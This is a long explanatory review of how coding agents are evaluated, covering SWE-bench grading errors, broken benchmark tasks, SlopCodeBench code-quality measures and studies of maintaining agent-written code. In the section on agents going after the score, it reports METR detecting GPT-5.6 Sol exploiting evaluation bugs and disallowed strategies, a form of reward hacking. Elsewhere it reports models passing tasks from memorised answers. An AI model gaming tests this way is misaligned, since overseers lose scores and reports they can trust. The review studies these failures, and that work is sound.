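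Yu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench's grading program, which reads test results from a text log, misread test names that ran over more than one line. As a result, 54% of the tasks had errors in their lists of tests to check, and 79 wrong patches had been accepted. Together, the two problems accounted for 169 wrongly accepted patches, fewer than four per agent, or less than one point of the average score. After the corrections, the leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up. This effect is small compared with the 6 points above, but UTBoost added tests to the benchmark's own selection rather than running each project's full suite, and it counted only the errors it caught, with no estimate of the rest. It also works only on tasks that at least one agent has solved.

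At the other extreme, *SWE-Bench+* (2024) manually checked the passing patches of an older agent built on GPT-4 and found that 22% of those on SWE-bench Verified were wrong or incomplete. The rate evidently depends on which agent wrote the patches and how strict the reviewers are.

### Code that the tests do not check

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) looked for unneeded changes in passing patches. Their 6,728 patches came from 18 recent models, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent on SWE-bench Verified. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if removing it didn't change the result.

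The median agent patch changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' patch, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a maintainer may well want. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own patches when graded the same way.

Under a stricter check the comparison reverses, with the agents 4.5 points worse than the developers. In this check, a language model writes extra inputs, and a block also counts as needed if it changes behaviour in the way the developers' patch did. Using the developers' patch as the standard favours the developers. The difference is small and its direction depends on the method, so it is weak evidence either way.

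Of all the blocks in the developers' patches, 33% could be removed without failing the task tests, but only 3% were unneeded under the stricter check. So for roughly 30% of the blocks, removal changed what the program did, yet every task test still passed. An agent that wrote the developers' exact patch but left out one of those blocks would have received the full reward.

Of the agents' unneeded code blocks that the researchers could probe, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to the ones in the issue. Some of these additions may be sensible precautions, but others make patches wrong. Of the 22 wrong patches in the PatchDiff sample, 8 were wrong because of changes that the developers had not made at all.

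Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code from 271 tasks. The task tests caught 77% of them. Tests the agents wrote themselves caught 68%, including about a fifth of the bugs the task tests missed.

A benchmark score doesn't measure how much unneeded code a model leaves behind. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 3.6 times as many unneeded code blocks per task. On a second benchmark of longer tasks (DeepSWE, which shares only its name with Together AI's agent), the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The study removed blocks one at a time, so it could misjudge code that works in pairs, and no human reviewer has confirmed that a maintainer would want the unneeded blocks removed.

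### Correct patches that fail

In the other direction, the largest audits come from OpenAI, which built SWE-bench Verified and later abandoned it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They concluded that 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, had serious flaws:

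- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. The developers of pylint, a code checker, had added a function named `get_annotation` while fixing an issue. The issue never mentions that name, but the hidden tests import it, so a working fix without a function of that name fails at once.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked things that nobody had asked for. One sympy pull request fixed three separate issues. The benchmark describes only one of them to the agent and then tests all three.
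- Another 7 had assorted problems.

Those 82 tasks are 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, so the true share could be higher. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated the share at 5 to 10%, after inspecting 40 tasks that none of the five leading agents could solve and finding 14 invalid. Epoch AI, which published that estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If 82 tasks are close to impossible, an agent working only from the issue should rarely score much above 84%. But the best model in the Copilot study solved 89.4%, so it passed roughly 29 or more of the flawed tasks. A likely reason, based on OpenAI's findings, is that models have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require an unstated parameter named `edit_only`, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter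 from a later Django release. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some golden patches or task descriptions from memory.

In training, such a task would usually give no signal, and a rare pass would reinforce guessing or remembering the developers' choice.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%).

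The 30% includes tasks whose tests are too weak, which leads to false acceptance, so it isn't a rate of false rejection. These tasks make up 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Subtracting them leaves 23 to 25% of tasks where the tests are too strict, or where the prompt misleads or leaves out a requirement. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so this may also be an underestimate. OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, but its audit of SWE-bench Verified also reported that memorised answers were inflating scores, including those of its own models.

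### Why METR found only one in 27

METR's maintainers read patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 issue in 27 (3.7%). This is well below the 16% of tasks reported as flawed, mostly because the two teams counted different things.

OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, while METR counted correct patches that the tests did reject. Most failing patches are wrong, and a sound test would have rejected them too. METR's standard was also higher, since its maintainers had to be willing to merge the patch, and they may refuse one that works.

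A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI's and METR's findings are consistent. Suppose 16 of every 100 tasks are flawed and always reject the agent's patch. If maintainers would merge 23% of attempts on those tasks, the same rate as overall, tests would wrongly reject about 4 mergeable patches per 100 attempts. About 42 of the 100 attempts fail, so about 9% of failures would be false rejections. That rate predicts two or three false rejections among 27 issues, and METR found one. The expected number is probably lower, because OpenAI's flawed tasks come from those that models find hard.

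The sample is also small. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from near zero to about 19%, and that range doesn't account for the patches being chosen non-randomly, from different projects than OpenAI's examples.

The rate will also change as agents improve. A weak agent fails mostly because its code is wrong, but once agents solve nearly all the sound tasks, a growing share of their remaining failures will be on tasks with faulty tests. METR's assumption that every failing patch was rightly rejected was reasonable for models from 2024 and 2025, but it would be much less safe for the models that OpenAI was worried about.

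### When the agent goes after the score

In the errors described so far, the agent tries to fix the issue and the tests wrongly accept or reject the result. An agent can also try to raise its score without fixing the issue, which researchers call reward hacking. Passes gained this way are also false acceptances, but how many there are depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the quality of the tests.

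METR (2026) ran into this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on its own suite of software tasks. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR then estimated the model's time horizon in three ways:

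| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and all the figures come from the same attempts. By comparison, switching from tests to maintainers' decisions changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon by a factor of seven.

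None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is neutral. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for cheating. Leaving it out means that several of the most informative long tasks have no attempts left, and long tasks were already scarce. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can change the estimate a lot.

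METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but had to rely on evidence from outside its own test suite: the model's other benchmark results and the long-term trend. Any cheating METR missed would count as success in even the 11.3-hour figure. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a model's cheating rate isn't fixed.

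Mistakenly accepting an attempt that cheated is worse in training than in evaluation. An evaluator can review suspicious attempts afterwards and publish three numbers. A training program has to give each episode a single reward, and rewarding undetected cheating makes it more likely. METR's report doesn't establish what led GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat, so the link to its training is only a plausible guess.

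### How much better tests could fix

METR's figures can be used to estimate how much of the gap between tests and maintainers comes from incorrect code. About 35 of every 58 passing patches were false acceptances. If 11% of passing patches are incorrect, that is about 6 of the 58, or nearly a fifth of the false acceptances. Running each project's full existing test suite would have caught four or five of those 6. If every undecided patch were also incorrect, the 6 would become 18, or half of the false acceptances.

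The share looks larger after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, because only about 17 of the 35 rejections are due to the agents, and 6 is more than a third of 17. An estimated one-fifth to two-fifths of the gap comes from tests that miss broken code, and better tests could close that part. The rest comes from things that tests don't measure, such as duplicated functions, verbose code and ignored conventions. This estimate combines two studies of different agents and assumes that maintainers would notice every wrong patch. It would be higher if many of the undecided patches were wrong.

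Fixing the tests that reject correct work wouldn't narrow the gap, and might widen it. More patches would pass, but METR's figures suggest that maintainers would still decline to merge most of them.

Even the errors that better tests could prevent are hard to eliminate. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen SWE-bench Verified, and UTBoost still found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. Tightening a test can also make it reject correct patches. Two-thirds of the patches in the PatchDiff sample differed from the golden patch on details that the issue left open, and a test that required the developers' choice would reject other reasonable solutions. Brand and Denain make the same point about adding tests that only the golden patch can pass. Somebody would have to decide what the issue should have said before tests could catch the wrong patches among those 51 without rejecting the right ones.

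## SlopCodeBench: agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own code. In the studies described so far, nobody had to build on code an agent had written. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and has to extend its own program, starting from the structure it chose earlier.

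The specification covers only what a user could see from outside, such as the commands the program accepts and the output it prints. The agent chooses the files, functions and classes, and it never sees the tests or their results. Each checkpoint starts in a fresh container that keeps the agent's files but not its earlier conversation, so the agent has to work out its past decisions from the code. SlopCodeBench tested 15 models in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The problems would work in any programming language, but the paper covers only Python because of the cost.

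Press reports often quote scores from an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark. Its quality measures were calculated differently, so those scores can't be compared with the ones below.

### One search tool, five checkpoints

In the problem `code_search`, the agent builds a command-line tool for finding things in source code. The requirements arrive in this order:

1. The tool takes a folder and a file of rules, and prints the position of every match. A rule is either an exact piece of text or a regular expression (a notation for text patterns). Only Python files count.
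2. The tool must also search JavaScript and C++ files, and a rule can name the languages it applies to.
3. A rule can be a fragment of code with placeholders. The rule `$X == $X`, for example, finds every comparison of something with itself. Text search can't do this reliably, so the tool has to parse each file into a syntax tree, which is the nested structure of its statements and expressions.
4. A rule can select a type of syntax, such as string literals, and can carry an automatic fix for whatever it finds.
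5. The tool must support Go, Rust and Java.

A developer who knew all the checkpoints in advance would keep language-specific code in one place and make every kind of rule return matches in the same format. The agent doesn't know the later checkpoints. If it writes Python's file extension and quirks into five different functions, it can still pass the first checkpoint, but it will have to find and edit all five functions at the second and again at the fifth.

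Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* shows some of the code agents wrote for the third checkpoint in the 20-problem version. GPT-5.2-Codex put the work in one function of over 140 lines, which looped over the list of rules twice and wrote out the code for building a match record four times. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, adding one branch to its existing function and putting the tree matching in a separate class. In a later post, Orlanski describes GPT-5.3 Codex building the right design and then abandoning it. At the first checkpoint, the model had both kinds of rule use the same code. At the third, it set the shared variable to an empty value and wrote a separate path for the new kind of rule.

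### How much the agents solved

The hidden tests come in four groups. Core tests check behaviour that the specification states or shows, error tests check how the program handles failure, functionality tests check the less obvious cases, and regression tests are all the tests from earlier checkpoints. SlopCodeBench reports three solve rates. A checkpoint is solved under the strict rate if every test passes, under the isolated rate if all the non-regression tests pass, and under the core rate if the core tests pass.

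SlopCodeBench reports the isolated rate because agents carry their mistakes from one checkpoint to the next. One problem asks for a server that runs commands on request. Orlanski reports that at the third checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected one type of input and passed 93 of 103 tests, while GPT-5.3 Codex passed 100. Two checkpoints later, Opus was still seven tests behind.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
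|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% |

No model completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best core rate. (The paper's text gives the best core rate to Opus 4.5, but its table gives it to Opus 4.6.) GPT-5.5's 29 solved checkpoints came from 18 problems, an average of fewer than two per problem. Agents usually got the main feature working but missed an edge case, and then extended a program that already had a fault.

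The rates also fall as a problem goes on, with the core rate dropping from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per checkpoint roughly doubles. The agents' messy code may explain the drop, but the later checkpoints may just be harder, as matching syntax trees is harder than matching text. A run that crashes also scores zero on every remaining checkpoint. Separating these causes would require having an agent attempt the same late checkpoint starting from a clean program, a comparison SlopCodeBench doesn't include.

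### Two measures of slop

Developers use "slop" to mean low-quality code produced in large quantities. Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of slop without running the code.

Structural erosion is their name for complexity piling up in a few functions. They start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is one plus the number of points where a function can branch, such as an `if` or a loop. Each function then gets a "mass", where SLOC is its number of source lines:

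mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

The square root makes length count for less than branching. The cutoff of 10 comes from Radon, a common tool for analysing Python code.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or belong to a duplicated block) / (all lines of code)

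The team wrote 137 patterns to detect wasteful code. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, gives examples on its leaderboard page, *SlopCode Bench*. They include converting data to text and straight back, and looping over the positions in a list when Python can loop over the items directly.

Here is an invented program of 100 lines, with two lines of imports and three functions:

| Function | Branch points | CC | Lines | Mass |
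|---|---|---|---|---|
| `load_file` | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `check_rows` | 3 | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| `main` | 11 | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |

Only `main` is above the cutoff, so erosion is 96 / (6 + 20 + 96) = 0.79. Suppose 18 lines match a wasteful pattern and one seven-line block appears twice, which makes 14 duplicated lines. If four lines fall into both groups, 18 + 14 − 4 = 28 lines count toward verbosity, which is 28 / 100 = 0.28.

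The example also shows a weakness in the erosion formula. If the agent splits `main` into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7, the program does the same thing and has the same 11 branch points, but erosion drops from 0.79 to 0 because no function's complexity exceeds 10.

### What happened to the code

A trajectory is one model's path through one problem. Erosion rose during 77% of trajectories, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

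Claude Opus 4.7's work on `forge`, a command-line tool for managing computing resources, shows how this happens. The tool's `main` function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 at the eighth. It first used Python's standard library to read the command-line options, but later used a handwritten loop in which each of seven options has two nearly identical branches, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. A single helper function could have replaced all 14 branches.

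Almost all the growth in verbosity came from copying. The amount of duplicated code rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by 0.3%. Orlanski traced one case in the 20-problem version, where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function to read numbers for a problem about digital circuits. One checkpoint later, the program also had to accept an unknown value, written X, and the agent wrote a 75-line near-copy that allowed it. It left both functions unchanged through four more checkpoints while the file grew past 5,000 lines.

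### Against 473 human repositories

The team computed the same measures for 473 maintained Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. It sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history, 13,667 in all, and treated each commit like a checkpoint.

| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, average level | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Human projects, average level | 0.19 | 0.34 |
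| Agents, rise per checkpoint | 0.0144 | 0.0264 |
| Human projects, rise per sampled commit | 0.0022 | 0.0053 |
| Agents, share of trajectories that got worse | 75.5% | 77% |
| Human projects, share that got worse | 68% | 53% |

On these figures, agent code is 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as human code, and its verbosity grows about 6.5 times as fast and its erosion about 5 times as fast. The difference in rates is the least reliable part of the comparison because the rates are measured per step, and the steps differ in size. A checkpoint adds a batch of features to a small program, and even late in a problem the agent changes lines equal to about 30% of the code. A step between two sampled commits in a large, mature project probably changes a much smaller share. Measuring the rates per line changed would be fairer and would probably shrink the gap.

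The difference in erosion level between agents and people is better supported, and most of it doesn't come from iteration. The average problem has 5.4 checkpoints, so the agent extends its code about 4.4 times. Erosion rises by 0.0264 each time, or about 0.12 in total, but the gap between agents and people is 0.34. By this rough calculation, most of the gap already existed at the first checkpoint, so a team that measured erosion once, at the end of an ordinary episode, would have seen most of it.

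The human projects are also far larger than the agents' programs, and one long `main` function counts for more in a small command-line tool than in a big library. The sample includes only human projects that somebody still maintains. The team also based its patterns partly on verbose code it had seen agents write, which biases the verbosity comparison against agents.

The measures also don't match reputation well. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub average 0.33 on erosion, and projects with over 10,000 stars average 0.37. Scikit-learn, one of the mature projects in METR's review, scores 0.41. The transformers library, which developers use to run language models, scores 0.45 on verbosity, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Duplication on that scale can be a reasonable design choice, but the formula counts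 it the same way as careless duplication.

### Asking for better code

METR had suggested that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems its reviewers found. Orlanski and colleagues tested this with three OpenAI models. Their baseline prompt, `just-solve`, asked only for a program that fully meets the specification. The `anti-slop` prompt added a list of habits to avoid, including oversized functions, needless defensive checks, trivial wrappers and long if/else ladders. The `plan-first` prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make it correct and then clean it up.

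| Model | Prompt | Strict | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | just-solve | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| | anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | just-solve | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
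| | plan-first | 9.7% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | just-solve | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.68 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.61 |

Both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity for all three models. Averaged over the models, `anti-slop` reduced erosion from 0.55 to 0.30 and verbosity from 0.37 to 0.25, while `plan-first` had a smaller effect. With `anti-slop`, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both had lower erosion than the human average of 0.34.

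The table averages over whole problems, so it can't show whether the code still got worse along the way. SlopCodeBench therefore also plots quality at each checkpoint. The prompted agents started at a better level but declined at much the same rate, about 1.3 points per checkpoint on average. Only GPT-5.4 with the `anti-slop` prompt produced code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last. That is one of three models, so the exception shouldn't be ignored, but it comes from a single run.

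The prompts improved the code but lowered the strict solve rate, by 2.4 points on average for `anti-slop` and 3.6 for `plan-first`, and raised costs by about 12%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.5, which solved 11 fewer checkpoints with `anti-slop` and 13 fewer with `plan-first`. The core rate rose by 0.8 points with `plan-first`. The strict rate is also fragile, because one early mistake can make an agent fail every later checkpoint in the problem.

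Each row of the table comes from a single run. When the project launched, Orlanski reported repeated runs on three problems with the same models and settings. The typical spread in the share of tests passed was about 12% of the average at the first checkpoint and 31% at the last. With that much variation, the drop in correctness could be real or due to chance. The improvements in erosion and verbosity are much larger and appear every time.

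Those gains may overstate how much the prompts help. The `anti-slop` list includes several things the formulas penalise, so an agent that follows it will score better even if the next developer finds the code no easier to change.

### Newer models

By 21 November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had 34 runs, including models that came out after the paper. The 15 main runs from the paper have the same figures in both places, and the erosion formula is the same, so solve rates and erosion are comparable:

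| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 3.84 |
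| GPT-5.5, high (in the paper) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 1.51 |

The best strict rate has risen slowly, from 29 checkpoints to 32. Erosion has followed no single trend across releases. Claude Opus improved from 0.76 with version 4.7 to 0.70 on medium effort and 0.50 on extra-high with version 5.5. But every OpenAI model on the page that is newer than GPT-5.5 has a worse erosion score than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Sol has the highest on the page, 0.79. Effort seems to matter too, though Claude Opus 5.5 cost four times as much on extra-high as on medium and solved slightly fewer checkpoints. The lowest erosion score, 0.28 for GPT-5.4, is easy to misread because it matches the paper's `anti-slop` run but isn't labeled as one.

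Verbosity is harder to compare. The leaderboard describes 205 rules, against the paper's 137. By the page's definitions, verbosity includes the lines these rules flag, yet the percentage of flagged lines is higher than verbosity in every row. Snorkel AI gave the same GPT-5.5 run a verbosity of 0.27 in a copy from 11 October and 0.32 by November. If the November column is right, GPT-6 Astra on extra high scores 0.16 and is less verbose than the average human project. That would be a notable change, but the page's inconsistencies make the result unreliable.

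### How far to trust the measures

Erosion and verbosity are proxies that matter because they might make later changes harder, but the link is weak in SlopCodeBench's own data. Orlanski and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.018 between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. They tried nine variants of the formula, and the best reached −0.136. Program length had a stronger correlation than any of them, at −0.212. Length also predicted the cost of the next checkpoint better than erosion did, at 0.502 against 0.167. Agents in this benchmark fail for so many reasons that a real effect could be hard to see. Testing whether such measures predict later failure requires experiments that give agents the same task on better and worse code.

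Tidier structure can even lead to more test failures in the short run. In a backup-scheduling problem that Orlanski describes, GPT-5.3 Codex moved its input checks into one well-organised structure at the third checkpoint. It also made the checks stricter, as the new specification called for, but older schedules lacked a field that the checks now required, and 28 tests from earlier checkpoints broke. GPT-5.3 Codex passed 18 of 68 tests, while Claude Opus 4.6, which left out the new checks, passed 53.

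The problems are also unlike most software work. Each program starts from nothing, and one agent writes all of it with no reviewer and no access to the tests. On most projects, a developer might catch the wrong input type at the third checkpoint, before two more rounds of work depended on it. The researchers wrote the problems, with 33 of the 36 credited to Orlanski, and dropped any that leading agents could solve in one attempt, which partly explains the low solve rates. The agents don't know the later requirements, but a human developer wouldn't either, and the researchers didn't have people attempt the same problems under the same rules.

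Two other benchmarks from 2026, *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues) and *EvoClaw* (Deng, Chen and colleagues), chain tasks together but score only the tests. Both draw their sequences from the histories of real public projects, so the agent begins with an architecture that people designed. This is closer to ordinary maintenance, but the agent never has to extend a design that is entirely its own. Public code also brings back the risk that models have memorised the answers, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. EvoClaw has 98 milestones, and according to Orlanski and colleagues, pass rates fall from 80% to 38% when agents build on their own earlier code. That supports the idea that long sequences are much harder for agents than single tasks. Test results alone can't show how much of the fall comes from code that was awkward to extend and how much from bugs left from earlier steps.

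## CodeThread and SWE-Maintain: does agent-written code make the next change harder?

SlopCodeBench couldn't show how much of the fall in agents' success came from harder tasks, awkward code or unfixed bugs. Neither can *ChainSWE* (2026), which gives agents a series of bug reports from real projects. In both benchmarks, the agent attempts each task only once, starting from the code it left after earlier tasks. Two research groups instead ran the same task twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code. The task, agent and tests stay the same, so a consistent difference in success should come from the starting code.

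Both groups measured an average loss of about five points on agent-written code. They disagree about whether any loss remains when that code works.

### How CodeThread swaps the author

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe their method, CodeThread, in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* It turns one ordinary benchmark task into two dependent ones:

1. The researchers take the project as it stood before the human fix and delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns. They keep each function's name and parameters, which leaves a skeleton.
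2. A language model writes a description of the missing functions, and an agent fills them in.
3. A filter runs the benchmark's tests on the agent's version. The version has to pass every pass-to-pass test, as evidence that the old behaviour is back. It also has to fail every fail-to-pass test, as evidence that the agent hasn't already resolved the benchmark's issue.
4. An agent then tries to resolve the original issue, once starting from the human code (human-then-agent) and once from the agent's code (agent-then-agent). The benchmark's usual tests decide whether it succeeded.

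The agent has little freedom in the skeleton step. In one example, it must restore `_cstack`, a function in the astronomy library astropy that joins two matrices side by side. The task description lists the arguments, the return value, the error to raise, the edge cases and four implementation steps. The average task covers about two files and three or four functions. CodeThread therefore compares two ways of writing a few functions inside an architecture that people designed.

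CodeThread's filter also leaves out cases where the agent's code was better than the human's. In a bug-fix task, the human code contains the bug by definition, so if the agent happens to write the function without the bug, it passes the fail-to-pass tests and the filter drops the task. It drops other tasks because the agent broke a pass-to-pass test. Patel and colleagues write that the filter kept a large majority of tasks, but their appendix has results on only 754 of the 1,377 tasks for the model MiniMax M2.5 and 704 for GLM 4.7.

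### Four models on agent-written code

The 1,377 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, its multilingual counterpart, SWE-bench Pro and FeatBench, a benchmark of new features. They cover 78 projects and ten programming languages. Each of four models attempted each task once per condition. The table covers the 406 tasks that passed the filter for all four models, and shows how many of them each model resolved on human code, then on agent code. (The counts follow from the published percentages.)

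| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | 71 → 66 | 62 → 61 | 65 → 62 | 74 → 68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | 17 → 16 | 15 → 16 | 20 → 19 | 21 → 20 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | 120 → 100 | 101 → 103 | 117 → 83 | 113 → 95 |
| FeatBench | 16 | 8 → 9 | 9 → 7 | 10 → 9 | 9 → 9 |

Every difference in the multilingual row comes from a single task, and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench comes from two, so these cells are weak evidence. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, where Claude lost a net 20 tasks, GLM 34 and MiniMax 18. GLM's 13.1-point loss there was the largest for any model on any benchmark.

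The total loss varied by model. GPT-5 had no net loss, resolving 187 of the 406 tasks in each condition. Claude and MiniMax each lost 25 tasks, or about 6 points, and GLM lost 39, or nearly 10. Refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, had the largest average loss, 8.2 points, and bug fixes had the smallest, 4.1. But there were only 70 refactoring tasks, and GPT-5 gained slightly on them.

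### What separated the losses from the wins

Patel and colleagues then looked at all the pairs in which the two conditions gave different results, including tasks outside the shared 406. In 292 of these 454 pairs (64.3%), the agent succeeded only on the human code, and in the other 162 only on the agent code. If the starting code made no difference, the pairs would split roughly evenly, and a lead of about 20 either way would be unsurprising. The actual lead of 130 is too large to blame on chance, even though results from four models on the same task aren't independent. Over roughly 2,500 pairs, it means the success rate was about 5 percentage points lower on agent code.

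In 162 cases, the result went the other way. Each condition ran only once, so it is unknown how many of the 454 results would change on a second run.

To find out what predicts the direction, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a case shifts the odds of an outcome. The outcome here is that only the human code led to success. They had complete data for 405 of the 454 cases. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature goes with losses on agent code:

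| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first change has higher cyclomatic complexity than the human's | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| ... higher cognitive complexity (a score that penalises nesting) | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| ... higher Halstead volume (a size measure that counts operators and operands) | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| ... more logical lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
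| Agent's first change altered input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| Second change is longer on agent code than on human code | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Other models usually solve the task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |

If 60% of such cases went against the agent code without altered checks, the odds would be 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.83 would give about 2.75 to 1, or 73%. None of the four standard measures of the inherited code detectably shifted the odds.

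The paper gives examples of the altered checks. In a C program, the human version of `clusterManagerMoveSlot` returned zero when a call failed, to alert its caller. The agent's version searched the error message for certain keywords and, if it found them, printed the error and continued. In a TypeScript program, the agent added a `disabled` property that the human version didn't have. Clicking an option no longer opened a dialog, and all nine follow-up tests failed because they waited for that dialog.

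In both examples, the agent's code differed from the human's in behavior, not just in structure, and the existing tests didn't cover the difference but the tests for the next issue did. The two starting versions therefore weren't functionally equivalent, although Patel and colleagues describe them that way because both passed the same tests. Many of these cases look like the false acceptances found in SWE-bench, except that here a later task exposed them.

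The regression supports this reading only moderately. A language model assigned the labels for altered checks. A person reviewed 50 of those labels and agreed on the relevant distinction in 48, but had seen the model's answers first. A different model's labels gave a similar odds ratio, 1.70. The regression tested twelve features, and only task difficulty would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The regression as a whole accounts for little of the variation (its McFadden R², a measure that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.069). The intervals for complexity are wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

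The researchers also asked a language model to trace individual failures. It examined the 262 losses in which the agent's first change differed from the human's in more than surface style. The difference was still there after the second change in 86% of them, and the failing test traced back to it in 54 (20.6%). In most of the rest, the failure was unrelated to the difference. Some of the 262 losses are presumably luck, like many of the 162 results in the other direction, so the 54 traced cases can also be measured against the lead of 130, of which they are about two-fifths.

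### SWE-Maintain: two histories for the same task

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent control of more than a few function bodies. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences ("episodes") of three changes ("events") each, built from the commit histories of 50 Python projects. The changes are small, with a median of one file and 17 lines in the developers' version, and the median instruction is 24 words long.

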